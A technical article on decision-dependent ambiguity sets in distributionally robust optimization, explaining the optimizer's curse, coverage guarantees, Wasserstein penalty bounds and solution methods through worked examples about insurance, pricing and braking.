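# Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Sets: Robust Optimization When Uncertainty Grows with Unfamiliar Actions

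## Background: why optimizers favour actions their models know least

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions whose outcome probabilities nobody knows exactly. The decision-maker defines an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over that set. In standard DRO, this set is the same for every action. A decision-dependent ambiguity set moves or widens with the action, so an action far from anything in the data is evaluated over a wider range of distributions than a routine one.

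The main reason to use decision-dependent ambiguity sets is that an optimizer searching a learned model for the best action tends to choose one whose value the model overestimates. The largest overestimates usually occur where data are scarcest.

### World models and expected cost

A world model predicts the distribution of outcomes of an action in a given state. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), writes this as p(s′, o′, r | s, a), the conditional distribution of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and an action a. Recent examples include MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that learns only the quantities its planning needs, and large simulators such as Genie and Cosmos. A simple table of crash frequencies by road and speed is also a world model.

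The usual way to choose an action with such a model is to assign a cost to each outcome and pick the action with the lowest expected cost. If x is the action, Z the uncertain outcome and ℓ(x, Z) the cost, then the expected cost under a distribution P is E_P[ℓ(x, Z)], the sum of each possible cost times its probability. For example, suppose a homeowner has a 5% chance of losing 100 and can buy full insurance for 6. Going without insurance has an expected cost of 5, so a homeowner who minimizes expected cost would not buy it.

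That answer depends on the chance being 5%. If it is really 7%, insurance was the better buy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), the most thorough recent survey of that method, identifies this as a basic weakness of the recipe. The recipe assumes a precisely known distribution, which decision-makers rarely have, and its answers can be sensitive to errors in that distribution.

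### The worst case over a set

DRO replaces the single distribution P with an ambiguity set 𝒫 and solves a min-max problem:

min over x of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] ]

For a fixed action, the inner maximum is the highest expected cost under any distribution in the set. The outer minimum then selects the action for which this cost is lowest. Suppose the homeowner has a best estimate of 5% but considers anything from 3% to 7% possible. Going uninsured now has a worst-case expected cost of 7. Insurance costs 6 under every distribution in the set, so the homeowner buys it under DRO.

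Robust optimization, an older method that Soyster proposed in 1973, ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. A decision-maker using it would pay any premium up to 100. At the other extreme, using an ambiguity set with one member amounts to minimizing expected cost. The size of the set therefore controls how cautious the decision is, and choosing that size is most of the practical difficulty.

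Early work built the set from moments. Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order, which Kuhn and colleagues treat as the start of the field, allowed every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those two numbers, though, so the set keeps implausible members even when ample data would rule them out. Much later work starts instead from a nominal distribution P₀, the model's best estimate, and admits everything within a radius ε of it:

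𝒫 = { P : D(P, P₀) ≤ ε }

Here D is some measure of distance between distributions. As data accumulate, the radius can shrink towards zero, and the set then shrinks towards P₀ alone.

One reason to plan for the worst member of the set comes from economics. In 1921, Knight and Keynes each distinguished outcomes with known probabilities from outcomes without them. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on an urn whose mix they do not know, and many prefer the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler later formalized this preference in a theory with the same worst-case form as DRO. But the fact that many people dislike ambiguity does not prove that they should. The optimizer's curse, described below, is a reason for caution that does not depend on taste.

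### Three distances

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is at distance 0.1 from a fair coin. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

The chi-square distance works with ratios. For each outcome z it divides the new probability p(z) by the nominal one p₀(z), subtracts one, squares the result, and averages using the nominal probabilities:

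χ²(P, P₀) = Σ p₀(z) · ( p(z)/p₀(z) − 1 )²

The chi-square distance between the 60% coin and the fair one is 0.04. If an event with a nominal probability of 1% shifts by the same ten percentage points, to 11%, the total variation distance is still 0.1, but the chi-square distance is about 1.01, roughly 25 times that of the coin.

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another while moving the sand as little as possible. If a car stops after exactly 30 metres under the nominal distribution but after exactly 31 in reality, the Wasserstein distance is 1 metre. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the car took 60 metres.

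The choice among the three distances matters a good deal for unfamiliar actions. Suppose a model's data contain no crashes, and the model gives crashes a probability of zero. The chi-square distance to any distribution that allows a crash is then infinite, so a chi-square set excludes crashes however large its radius. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can include them. An outcome is called "popping" if it has zero probability under the nominal distribution but positive probability under the worst case. An earlier review with the same title, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), explains the term. Kuhn and colleagues add that most work on total variation sets uses a restricted version, limited to outcomes that the nominal distribution already allows. For a safety problem, that restriction removes the main advantage of total variation.

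### The optimizer's curse

From here on, value means cost with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and picking the top-ranked option selects for both.

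The proof takes two inequalities, set out by Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Write V for estimates and v for true values. Let c be the chosen option, with the highest estimate, and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − v(c) ≥ V(c) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second holds because c has the higher estimate. The last term is the error at an option fixed in advance, so it averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The first term, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more.

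Smith and Winkler, whose figures Ben-Haim reproduces, calculate the expected disappointment for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. It is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.48 with nine and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between options reduce the disappointment because they help the best one to win, but the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. Errors that all the options share cause less disappointment, because they shift every estimate together and favour none.

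These figures apply when every estimate is equally precise. Suppose instead that a decision-maker has ten actions, all with a true value of 0. Nine are familiar and have been tried a hundred times each, while the tenth has been tried once. If single trials scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, an average over n trials has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for each familiar action and 1 for the unfamiliar one. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest estimate.

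1. The best of the nine familiar estimates averages 1.48 × 0.1 = 0.148. It varies little around that figure, so the calculation can treat it as fixed.
2. The unfamiliar estimate follows a standard normal distribution and wins when it exceeds 0.148. The probability is 1 − Φ(0.148) = 0.44, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. When it wins, its average is φ(0.148) / 0.44 = 0.395 / 0.44, or about 0.9, where φ is the normal density. Its true value is 0, so all of this is error.

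The decision-maker therefore picks the least-known of ten equally good actions 44% of the time, and then overrates it by about 0.9. When a familiar action wins, the overestimate is only about 0.15. The overestimate averages 0.48 over both cases, compared with 0.15 if all ten actions had been tried a hundred times. The estimate for the unfamiliar action is too low as often as it is too high, but when it is too low the decision-maker picks another action, so the error has no consequence.

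When all ten actions are equally good, choosing one because of a bad estimate does no harm. It does harm when the unfamiliar action is worse than the others. If that action's true value is −0.5, it is still chosen whenever its error exceeds 0.648, about 26% of the time, and each time the decision-maker loses half a unit of value. A bad estimate also does harm if someone relies on the estimate itself, for instance to certify that an action's expected damage stays below a legal limit.

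Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines the estimates with a prior distribution over true values and ranks the options by the result. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions an overlapping article that the blogger published a year after Smith and Winkler's, using the same kind of analysis. The remedy removes the curse if the prior is right, but the size of the correction depends on that prior. If true values spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction cuts an unfamiliar action's estimate from 0.9 to 0.18 and a familiar action's from 0.148 to 0.14, leaving the unfamiliar action only slightly ahead. If the standard deviation is 2, the 0.9 falls only to 0.72 and the unfamiliar action keeps a wide lead. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where these distributions come from, and ambiguity sets are meant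 for decision-makers who cannot justify choosing just one.

### Model exploitation

When the estimates come from a world model and an optimizer searches over many actions, the curse is called model exploitation. The optimizer chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. This requires no intent to exploit the model, since choosing the action with the highest estimate is enough to cause it.

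Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a study of planning for self-driving cars, state the problem for planners in two propositions. Call the model's error at a candidate plan its predicted value minus its true value. If the model is unbiased at every fixed candidate, the average error at the chosen plan is at least as large as the average regret, meaning the true value lost by not choosing the best plan. And in every single case, without any assumption about bias,

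regret ≤ (error at the chosen plan) − (error at the best plan)

When a planner compares two plans, an error common to both cancels. The comparison can go wrong when the model overestimates one candidate more than another, and the optimizer's search determines which candidate that is. A world model can thus be accurate on average over its training data and still lead to poor plans, because the planner may choose a plan unlike any in those data. Qu and colleagues cite work from 2018 onwards on planners that favour overestimated candidates.

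Error is usually largest where data are scarce, partly because of sampling noise, the 1/√n in the ten-action example. A model must also extrapolate beyond its data, and many different extrapolations fit the same data equally well. The data are also skewed. Logs of competent driving, for example, contain few late brakings and few of the crashes that follow, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting either. People also tend to discover mistakes about familiar actions, because they take those actions and see what happens, while a mistake about an untried action can last indefinitely.

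Scarce data is a warning that a model's predictions may be wrong, but it is an imperfect measure of their error. A model built on well-tested physics can predict accurately far from any recorded trial, and a faulty sensor can spoil predictions about even the most routine action.

### Sets of distributions in guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee rests on a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper warns that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". It therefore calls for a world model that can handle both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, for which no single probability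 is available. Ambiguity sets have a natural place in such a model.

Sets of distributions are one way to do so. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as returning a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and they mention credal sets as an example. A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. When the list of outcomes is finite, the fixed-radius sets defined above are all credal sets. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) described it as an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the wider programme.

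The definition allows the set to differ between actions but does not specify how large each set should be. Using the same radius for every action is simplest, but it fails in the ten-action example. Let the outcome of each action be its value, and give every action a Wasserstein set of radius r around its own nominal distribution. The worst expected value of each action is then its estimate minus r, so the ranking does not change and the unfamiliar action still wins 44% of the time.

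A larger radius makes matters worse. Suppose r = 2, which is enough to cover most errors in the unfamiliar estimate, and there is a fallback option worth −0.5 for certain. To beat the fallback, an action needs an estimate above 1.5. For a familiar action, that would take an error of fifteen standard deviations, but the unfamiliar action's estimate exceeds 1.5 about 7% of the time. Using the same radius for every action therefore rules out the nine familiar actions but still allows the unfamiliar one to be chosen. The remaining question is how the set should depend on the action.

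## The set that moves with the action: definition, guarantee and a worked choice

A decision-dependent ambiguity set gives each action x its own set of distributions, 𝒫(x). The decision-maker then solves

min over x of [ max over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] ]

This differs from standard DRO only in that 𝒫 has become 𝒫(x). The inner maximum is the robust value of the action, written R(x). It is a cost, so lower is better. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, study the problem in this form for five families of sets, including sets based on moments, on the Wasserstein distance and on ratio-based distances such as chi-square. For a set built around a nominal distribution, the definition is

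𝒫(x) = { P : D(P, P₀(x)) ≤ ε(x) }

The action can enter through the centre P₀(x), through the radius ε(x), or through both.

### Why the centre moves and why the radius moves

The centre of the set should move when the action changes the distribution of outcomes. A shop that raises its price will sell fewer units on average, so the set of plausible sales distributions should shift towards lower sales. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, model a shop where mean demand for a product falls as its own price rises and grows as the prices of its substitutes rise. In their other application, opening a facility raises demand among nearby customers. Operations researchers call uncertainty that depends on the decision endogenous uncertainty. A world model needs nothing added to handle it, because its prediction is already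 conditional on the action.

The radius should vary with the action when the action affects how well the decision-maker can predict the outcome. Suppose a shop has charged €10 for years, so it has sales data at €10 but none at €20. If it has no idea how demand responds to price, it can use the €10 data as its best guess of demand at every price and widen the set as the price moves away from €10. One of Luo and Mehrotra's constructions works this way, centring the set for every decision on samples observed under a single decision and varying only the radius.

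Luo and Mehrotra mostly don't specify the radius function. They suggest collecting samples under several trial decisions, fitting a statistical model of how the set's parameters depend on the decision, and extrapolating to other decisions. This is reasonable near the trial decisions, but far from them the extrapolated radius is itself a prediction about unfamiliar actions and can be wrong for the same reasons as the world model.

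Much of the literature moves only the centre of the set with the action. Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, interpolate between the outcomes recorded at different prices to get a nominal distribution for each price, then use the same radius for all of them. That radius has to be large enough for the price farthest from the data, so one gap in the records enlarges the set for every price, including the best-known ones.

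A set's width can also depend on the action for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Rahimian and Mehrotra allow the true mean demand to differ from the predicted mean by up to a fixed percentage. With a margin of 10%, a price with a predicted demand of 100 gets the range 90 to 110, and a price with a predicted demand of 50 gets 45 to 55. The second range is half as wide, even if nobody has ever charged that price.

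A novelty-dependent radius is larger for actions with less, or more distant, supporting data. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, suppose each action's Wasserstein set has a radius of two standard errors, which is 0.2 for a familiar action and 2 for the unfamiliar one. The worst-case value of the best familiar action then averages 0.148 − 0.2 = −0.052, so the unfamiliar action needs an estimate above 1.948 to be chosen. That happens about 2.6% of the time, compared with 44% under a fixed radius. If the unfamiliar action's true value is −0.5, the decision-maker chooses it less than 1% of the time instead of 26%.

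The same penalty also counts against good unfamiliar actions. If the tenth action had a true value of +0.5, it would be the best of the ten, and the decision-maker would choose it about 7% of the time instead of 64%.

### The basic guarantee

Let P\*(x) be the true distribution of outcomes when the decision-maker takes action x. The sets have uniform coverage at level 1 − β if

Pr( P\*(x) is in 𝒫(x) for every available x ) ≥ 1 − β

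The probability is over possible samples of the data. A different sample would have produced different sets, and uniform coverage means that at most a share β of samples would produce even one set that does not contain its true distribution.

Uniform coverage gives an upper bound on the true expected cost of whatever action the optimizer picks. For any sample in which every action's set contains its true distribution, the action with the lowest robust value, x̂, has a true expected cost no higher than that value.

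1. Since this holds for every action, it holds for x̂, so P\*(x̂) is in 𝒫(x̂).
2. R(x̂) is the highest expected cost under any distribution in 𝒫(x̂), so it is at least the expected cost under P\*(x̂).

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − β,

E_{P\*(x̂)}[ℓ(x̂, Z)] ≤ R(x̂)

Neither step depends on how the optimizer found x̂. The bound holds for any action that the sets cover, whether a partial search, a committee or an adversary picked it. The optimizer's curse does not undermine the bound, which already allows for the errors at every action the optimizer could select.

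Because x̂ has the lowest robust value, its true expected cost is also at most R(x) for every other action x. For example, if a well-understood fallback has a robust value of 10, the chosen action's true expected cost is at most 10, however unfamiliar it is.

Qu, Jia and You prove this guarantee for their pricing sets. They also tested it in a simulated problem with three pricing periods, where the bound held over a wide range of radii. Their proof of coverage assumes that the true distribution changes at a limited rate as the action changes. The simulation was an easy test of the method because its demand changes smoothly with price. A decision-maker with real data has to supply the limit from outside knowledge, because no finite set of observations can rule out a sudden change between two prices that the shop has tried.

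The guarantee is also about average cost. A single outcome can be far worse than R(x̂) even when every set is correct.

### Covering every action at once

It is much easier to make each set cover its own true distribution with high probability than to make all the sets do so simultaneously. The difference matters a great deal when an optimizer chooses among many actions.

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and each action's set contains its true distribution with probability 95%. The expected number of sets that miss is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, whether or not the misses are independent. The optimizer selects an action for its low robust value rather than at random, and a set that misses because its costs are too low gives its action a low robust value.

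For example, suppose every action has a true expected cost of 0. The cost equals the outcome, and each nominal distribution has the right shape but a mean that is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, independent across actions. The Wasserstein distance between the nominal and true distributions is then the size of the error, so a radius of 1.96 gives each action 95% coverage. The lowest of 1,000 such estimates averages −3.24. Adding the radius gives the chosen action a robust value of about −1.28, well below its true cost of 0. The guarantee fails for practically every sample, even though about 95% of the sets contain the true distribution.

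The standard repair uses the union bound, by which the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances. With m actions, the decision-maker builds each set to miss with probability at most β/m, so the chance that any set misses is at most m × β/m = β. For 95% uniform coverage of 1,000 actions, each set needs 99.995% coverage on its own. In the example, this raises the radius from 1.96 to 4.06, and the chosen action's robust value averages 0.82, safely above its true cost.

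With this repair, the radius grows slowly as the number of actions increases. For normal errors, going from one action to a thousand roughly doubles the radius, and going to a million raises it only to about 5.45. The union bound also needs no assumption about how the errors at different actions relate to each other. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, also use simultaneous coverage to put a valid interval around the best-looking of several treatments or models. If the intervals cover all the candidates simultaneously, they cover the winner too, even though the winner was selected using the same data.

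The union bound fails when there are infinitely many possible actions, as with a price or a steering angle. Qu, Jia and You apply it only to the prices that appear in the data, and use their assumption about the rate of change to extend coverage to the prices in between. They also give prices with fewer samples a larger share of β, the permitted error, to keep the single shared radius as small as possible.

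For a finite list of actions, the union bound can be needlessly conservative when most are clearly bad. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction concentrates the permitted error on candidates close to the top. Its interval for the winner is never wider than the ordinary simultaneous one, and it shrinks to the uncorrected interval when the winner is far ahead. But the method is designed for the candidate with the best estimate. An optimizer that minimizes robust value may pick the second- or third-ranked action, and the intervals widen for candidates further from the top.

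Uniform coverage limits how often the sets fail across all possible samples, but not how often they fail among the samples where the optimizer picks a particular action. In the earlier example of ten actions, all with a true value of 0, applying the union bound at 95% makes each radius 2.81 standard errors. The decision-maker then picks the unfamiliar action for only about 0.4% of samples, but in about two thirds of those cases its calculated worst-case value is higher than its true value.

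*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) addresses this gap for statistical estimates, with intervals that keep their coverage for the winners actually selected. When several candidates are close, existing conditional intervals can be unstable and sometimes infinitely long. Uniform coverage is usually more practical for a decision-maker who can tolerate only limited conservatism, but a surprising choice deserves more suspicion than a nominal 5% error rate would justify.

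### The radius as a penalty

For many problems, the worst case over a Wasserstein set reduces to the nominal cost plus a penalty. Suppose the cost of an action changes by at most L for each unit of change in the outcome:

|ℓ(x, z) − ℓ(x, z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. If an extra metre of stopping distance never adds more than 3 to the loss, then L = 3 is a valid choice. Let P be any distribution in a 1-Wasserstein set with centre P₀(x) and radius ε(x).

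1. There is a way to turn P₀(x) into P that moves probability mass an average distance of at most ε(x), or as close to that as one likes.
2. Mass that moves a distance d changes in cost by at most L · d.
3. Averaging over all the mass, the expected cost rises by at most L · ε(x).

An expected cost also cannot exceed the highest possible loss. Putting the two limits together,

R(x) ≤ min{ E_{P₀(x)}[ℓ(x, Z)] + L · ε(x), highest possible loss }

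*Decision-dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Fonseca and Junca, 2023) gives this bound and conditions under which it is exact. They are that the distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance with the Euclidean norm, outcomes can fall anywhere in the space, the loss is convex and unbounded in the outcome, and L is the smallest constant that works. Convexity matters because the slope of a convex loss never decreases as the outcome moves outward along a line. A distribution in the set can therefore have a small amount of mass far out, where the loss is steepest, which raises the expected loss by almost L for each unit of distance.

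When the loss is linear in the outcome, one worst-case distribution shifts every outcome by the same distance ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, as Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026) show in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*.

The penalty can be far too large when these conditions don't hold. Suppose a car stops at exactly 25 metres under the nominal distribution. The loss is zero up to 30 metres, rises steadily to 100 at 31 metres, and stays at 100 beyond that. The steepest slope is 100 per metre, so a radius of half a metre gives a bound of 50. But probability mass has to move 6 metres to reach the full loss of 100. With an average movement of half a metre, at most one twelfth of the mass can get there, so the actual worst-case expected loss is about 8.3.

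If the cost jumps at 30 metres instead of climbing, no finite L exists and the penalty form does not apply. A loss of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise always has such a jump, so limits on the probability of a crash need different tools.

A total variation set of radius ε allows at most a share ε of the probability to move, and whatever moves can raise the loss by no more than the gap between the highest and lowest loss. The penalty is therefore at most ε times that gap, even if the loss function has jumps.

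The penalty is larger for decision-makers who care about bad tails. Instead of the expected cost, they may use the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, known as conditional value-at-risk. According to a result set out by Kuhn and colleagues, the 1-Wasserstein bound for this measure is the nominal risk plus L · ε / 0.05, so the penalty is twenty times as large. An error in the model distorts the measure much more if it falls entirely within the tail.

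### Three actions

Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, with nominal costs of 10, 8 and 5. The cost equals the outcome, so L = 1 and the penalty is exact. A and B are well supported by data, with radii of 0.5 and 1. C is unlike anything in the records and has a radius of 6.

| Action | Nominal cost | Robust value with a fixed radius of 2 | Own radius | Robust value with own radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
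| A | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 |

A decision-maker who minimizes nominal cost picks C. One who uses a fixed radius of 2 also picks C, because adding 2 to every cost does not change their order. The fixed radius gives C a robust value of 7, although an expected cost as high as 11 is consistent with the data. A decision-maker who uses novelty-dependent radii picks B, and if the sets have uniform coverage, B's true expected cost is at most 9.

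C might still be the best action. Its expected cost could be anywhere from −1 to 11, and much of that range lies below B's. The decision-maker rejects C because the data do not rule out an expected cost above 9.

The choice depends on the size of the radii as well as their order. It would be C if C's radius were below 4. If the decision-maker multiplies all three radii by the same factor k to adjust overall caution, the choice is C when k is below 0.6, B between 0.6 and 4, and A above 4. As caution grows, the choice moves towards the action with the best data, whatever its nominal cost. With a fixed radius, the choice is C at every level of caution.

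The penalty form also limits how much the decision-maker can lose by playing safe. Let x\* be the action with the lowest true expected cost, and assume that the sets cover. Every distribution in 𝒫(x\*) is within ε(x\*) of the centre, and so is the true one, so any two of them are at most 2ε(x\*) apart. It follows that

true cost of x̂ ≤ R(x̂) ≤ R(x\*) ≤ true cost of x\* + 2L · ε(x\*)

Qu, Jia and You prove this with their single shared radius. With a radius for each action, the loss depends on how well the data support the best action. If A is truly best, choosing B loses at most 1. If C is truly best, the bound is 12, which is too large to be much of a guarantee. An action chosen with novelty-dependent radii therefore does nearly as well as the best familiar action, but it can do much worse than an excellent action that nobody has tried.

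### When some actions are more sensitive than others

A fixed radius leaves the ranking unchanged if L is the same for all actions and the penalty is exact. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that this happens in the newsvendor problem. The loss is equally sensitive to demand for every order quantity, so the robust problem has the same solutions as minimizing the average cost over past data, whatever the radius. They suggest that this could explain why the simpler method does surprisingly well on new data in such problems. The fixed radius changes only the cost estimate, making it more cautious.

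When L differs between actions, a fixed radius can change the choice. This is why the homeowner bought insurance under standard DRO. L is 0 with insurance, because the homeowner's cost never varies, and 1 without it, so only going uninsured carries a penalty.

But sensitivity is different from novelty. In Rahimian and Mehrotra's version of the newsvendor problem, the shop chooses the price as well as the quantity. It loses the price minus the salvage value on each unit by which demand falls short of the order, and pays a back-order fee on each unit by which demand exceeds it. L is the larger of the two. With a salvage value of 2 and a fee of 3, L is 8 at a price of 10, and 18 at a price of 20. A fixed radius of 5 units of demand adds at most 40 at the lower price and at most 90 at the higher one. This pushes the shop towards the lower price even if it has charged 20 for years and never tried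 10.

Fonseca and Junca's own sets depend on the action in this way. They start from a sample of outcomes whose distribution is the same for every action. For each action, they compute the cost of each sampled outcome, which gives a nominal distribution of costs, and put a Wasserstein set around it. The set's radius is ε times the sensitivity of that action's cost to the outcome, so actions with more volatile costs get wider sets. Every action has the same amount of data, so the radius cannot reflect how familiar an action is.

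The ranking of actions depends on the product L(x) · ε(x), so a radius that varies can still have no effect on the choice. Bomze and colleagues study problems in which the decision-maker divides one unit among n items, as in a portfolio, to minimise a quadratic function of the shares. The sensitivity L(x) is then the sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 if everything goes into one item and 0.1 if it is spread equally over ten. With a fixed radius, spreading therefore lowers the penalty. If the radius is instead a constant γ divided by the sum of squared shares, the equal spread has ten times the radius of the single item, but every action receives the same penalty γ, and the solution is the same as with no robustness.

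Bomze and colleagues also propose a radius for decisions that look too good to be true. It equals γ divided by the nominal cost, which must be positive, so the set widens as the predicted cost falls. The rule targets the optimizer's curse and needs no record of which actions are familiar, but it therefore penalizes a well-tested low-cost action as heavily as an untested one with the same predicted cost. With this radius, the decision-maker would still choose C over A and B until γ exceeded 40, by which point the radii of the well-known actions A and B would have reached 4 and 5.

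## Solving the problem, and what action-dependence gains and costs

With three actions, the decision-maker can compute each robust value separately and pick the lowest. This is impractical when the action is a price, a steering angle or a choice of 10 sites out of 20, which has 184,756 combinations. An optimizer then has to search over actions and distributions together, and the search becomes harder when the ambiguity set depends on the action.

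### From a min-max problem to a single minimization

Luo and Mehrotra solve the problem in three steps, described below for a Wasserstein set. Their main results assume that the outcome is one of a finite list z₁, …, z_N that is the same for every action.

1. Fix the action x, so that only the probabilities remain unknown. Let pᵢ be the nominal probability of zᵢ, and let wᵢₖ be the probability that moves from zᵢ to zₖ. The worst-case expected cost is the largest possible total of wᵢₖ · ℓ(x, zₖ). The mass leaving each zᵢ must add up to pᵢ, and the average distance moved must be at most ε(x). All of this is linear in w, so it is a linear program.

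2. Replace the maximization with its dual. The dual of a linear program that maximizes is another linear program that minimizes, and the two have the same optimal value whenever the first has a finite one. Here the dual is

min over λ ≥ 0 and v of [ Σ pᵢ · vᵢ + ε(x) · λ ]

subject to vᵢ ≥ ℓ(x, zₖ) − λ · |zᵢ − zₖ| for every i and k.

3. Merge the two minimizations. The decision-maker was minimizing over x a quantity that is now itself a minimum over λ and v. Minimizing over x, λ and v together gives the same answer.

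The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of distance moved. For mass that starts at zᵢ, vᵢ is the highest loss it can reach after subtracting this penalty. In the earlier braking example, the car stops at 25 metres under the nominal distribution, and the loss reaches 100 at 31 metres. Mass can stay at 25 metres with no loss or penalty, or move 6 metres to a loss of 100 with a penalty of 6λ, so v is the larger of 0 and 100 − 6λ. With a radius of half a metre, v + 0.5λ is lowest at λ = 16.7, where it equals 8.3. This matches the worst-case expected loss found earlier by moving one twelfth of the mass. If the road surface is unfamiliar and the radius is 3 metres, the same λ gives a worst-case expected loss of 50.

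Any λ and v that satisfy the dual's constraints give an upper bound on the action's worst-case cost, even if they are not optimal. This is useful for safety because a solver that stops early on the dual may return a poor action or a loose bound, but it cannot understate the worst case, as it could if it stopped early on the original maximization.

### Where convexity is lost

A function is convex if its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. In a convex minimization problem, any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest overall. With a fixed radius ε, the term ε · λ is linear. If the loss is also convex in the action, the merged problem is convex, and standard solvers can solve large instances of it.

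With a radius that depends on the action, the term becomes ε(x) · λ, which is not convex in general because the optimizer can vary both factors. For example, the product is 0 at (ε, λ) = (0, 2) and at (2, 0), but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1). A solver that only moves downhill can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the best action. To be sure of finding the best action, a solver has to divide the range of the variables into regions, bound the objective in each one, and discard regions that cannot contain the minimum.

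The same thing happens with other kinds of set, because taking the dual turns the limits in the original constraints into coefficients of the multipliers. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a set by upper limits ϑ₁(x), ϑ₂(x), … on the averages of chosen functions of the outcome, such as demand or its square. Their merged problem contains the sum of λⱼ · ϑⱼ(x). Luo and Mehrotra get similar products for sets based on covariance matrices or on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They leave the resulting problems to general global optimization methods.

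The problem of choosing an action can still be convex despite the product of λ and the radius. Where the penalty form holds exactly, λ always equals L, so the total cost is the nominal cost plus L times the radius, which is convex if the nominal cost and the radius are both convex.

### Cutting surfaces

If the outcome can be any number in a range, the merged problem has infinitely many constraints. Luo and Mehrotra describe a standard method, the cutting-surface algorithm, that adds constraints only as it needs them:

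1. Solve the problem with only the constraints collected so far.
2. Find the outcome whose constraint this solution violates most.
3. Stop if the violation is within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, add that constraint and return to step 1.

Suppose the car can stop anywhere up to 40 metres, and the algorithm starts with only the constraint for 25 metres. The first solution is λ = 0, with a worst case of 0. This violates the constraints for all stopping distances from 31 metres up equally, so suppose the algorithm adds the one for 40 metres. The worst case rises to 3.3, and the largest violation is now at 31 metres. Adding that constraint gives the correct worst case of 8.3. The intermediate answers are too low because they leave out harmful outcomes, so the early-stopping protection described above does not apply until the algorithm finishes.

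The algorithm finishes in a finite number of rounds if the variables are bounded and the constraint functions are continuous. A loss that jumps at the moment of a crash does not meet the second condition. Each round also requires the global minimum of the problem in step 1, which still contains the product ε(x) · λ.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The products are easier to remove when the action consists of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose x is 1 if a company opens a warehouse and 0 if it does not, and that opening it raises the radius from 2 to 5. The product is then (2 + 3x) · λ = 2λ + 3xλ. If λ never needs to exceed some number M, the solver can replace xλ with a new variable u and require

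0 ≤ u ≤ M · x and λ − M · (1 − x) ≤ u ≤ λ

The first condition forces u to be 0 when x = 0, and the second forces u to equal λ when x = 1. Both conditions are linear, so the only remaining difficulty from this term is that x must be 0 or 1, which integer-programming solvers handle routinely.

The replacement needs an upper bound M on the multipliers that leaves the optimal value unchanged. Rahimian and Mehrotra prove that such a bound exists for their sets. For the Wasserstein dual above, M can be the steepest slope of the loss between any two listed outcomes, because raising the multiplier beyond that slope no longer changes where mass moves.

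### A radius with a closed form

The multiplier disappears in the standard quadratic problem, the portfolio-like problem of Bomze and colleagues described earlier. The problem is to choose shares x₁, …, x_n that minimize the sum of xᵢ · xⱼ · Qᵢⱼ over all pairs, where the matrix Q is uncertain. Bomze and colleagues derive the result in three steps.

1. The cost is linear in Q, so its expected value depends only on the mean of Q.
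2. The means of all distributions within Wasserstein distance θ of the nominal one fill exactly a ball of radius θ around the nominal mean Q̄. A mean cannot move further than the mass does on average, and shifting the whole distribution reaches every point in the ball.
3. Over that ball, a linear function rises by at most θ times the length of its vector of coefficients. The coefficients here are the products xᵢ · xⱼ, and their length is the sum of the squared shares.

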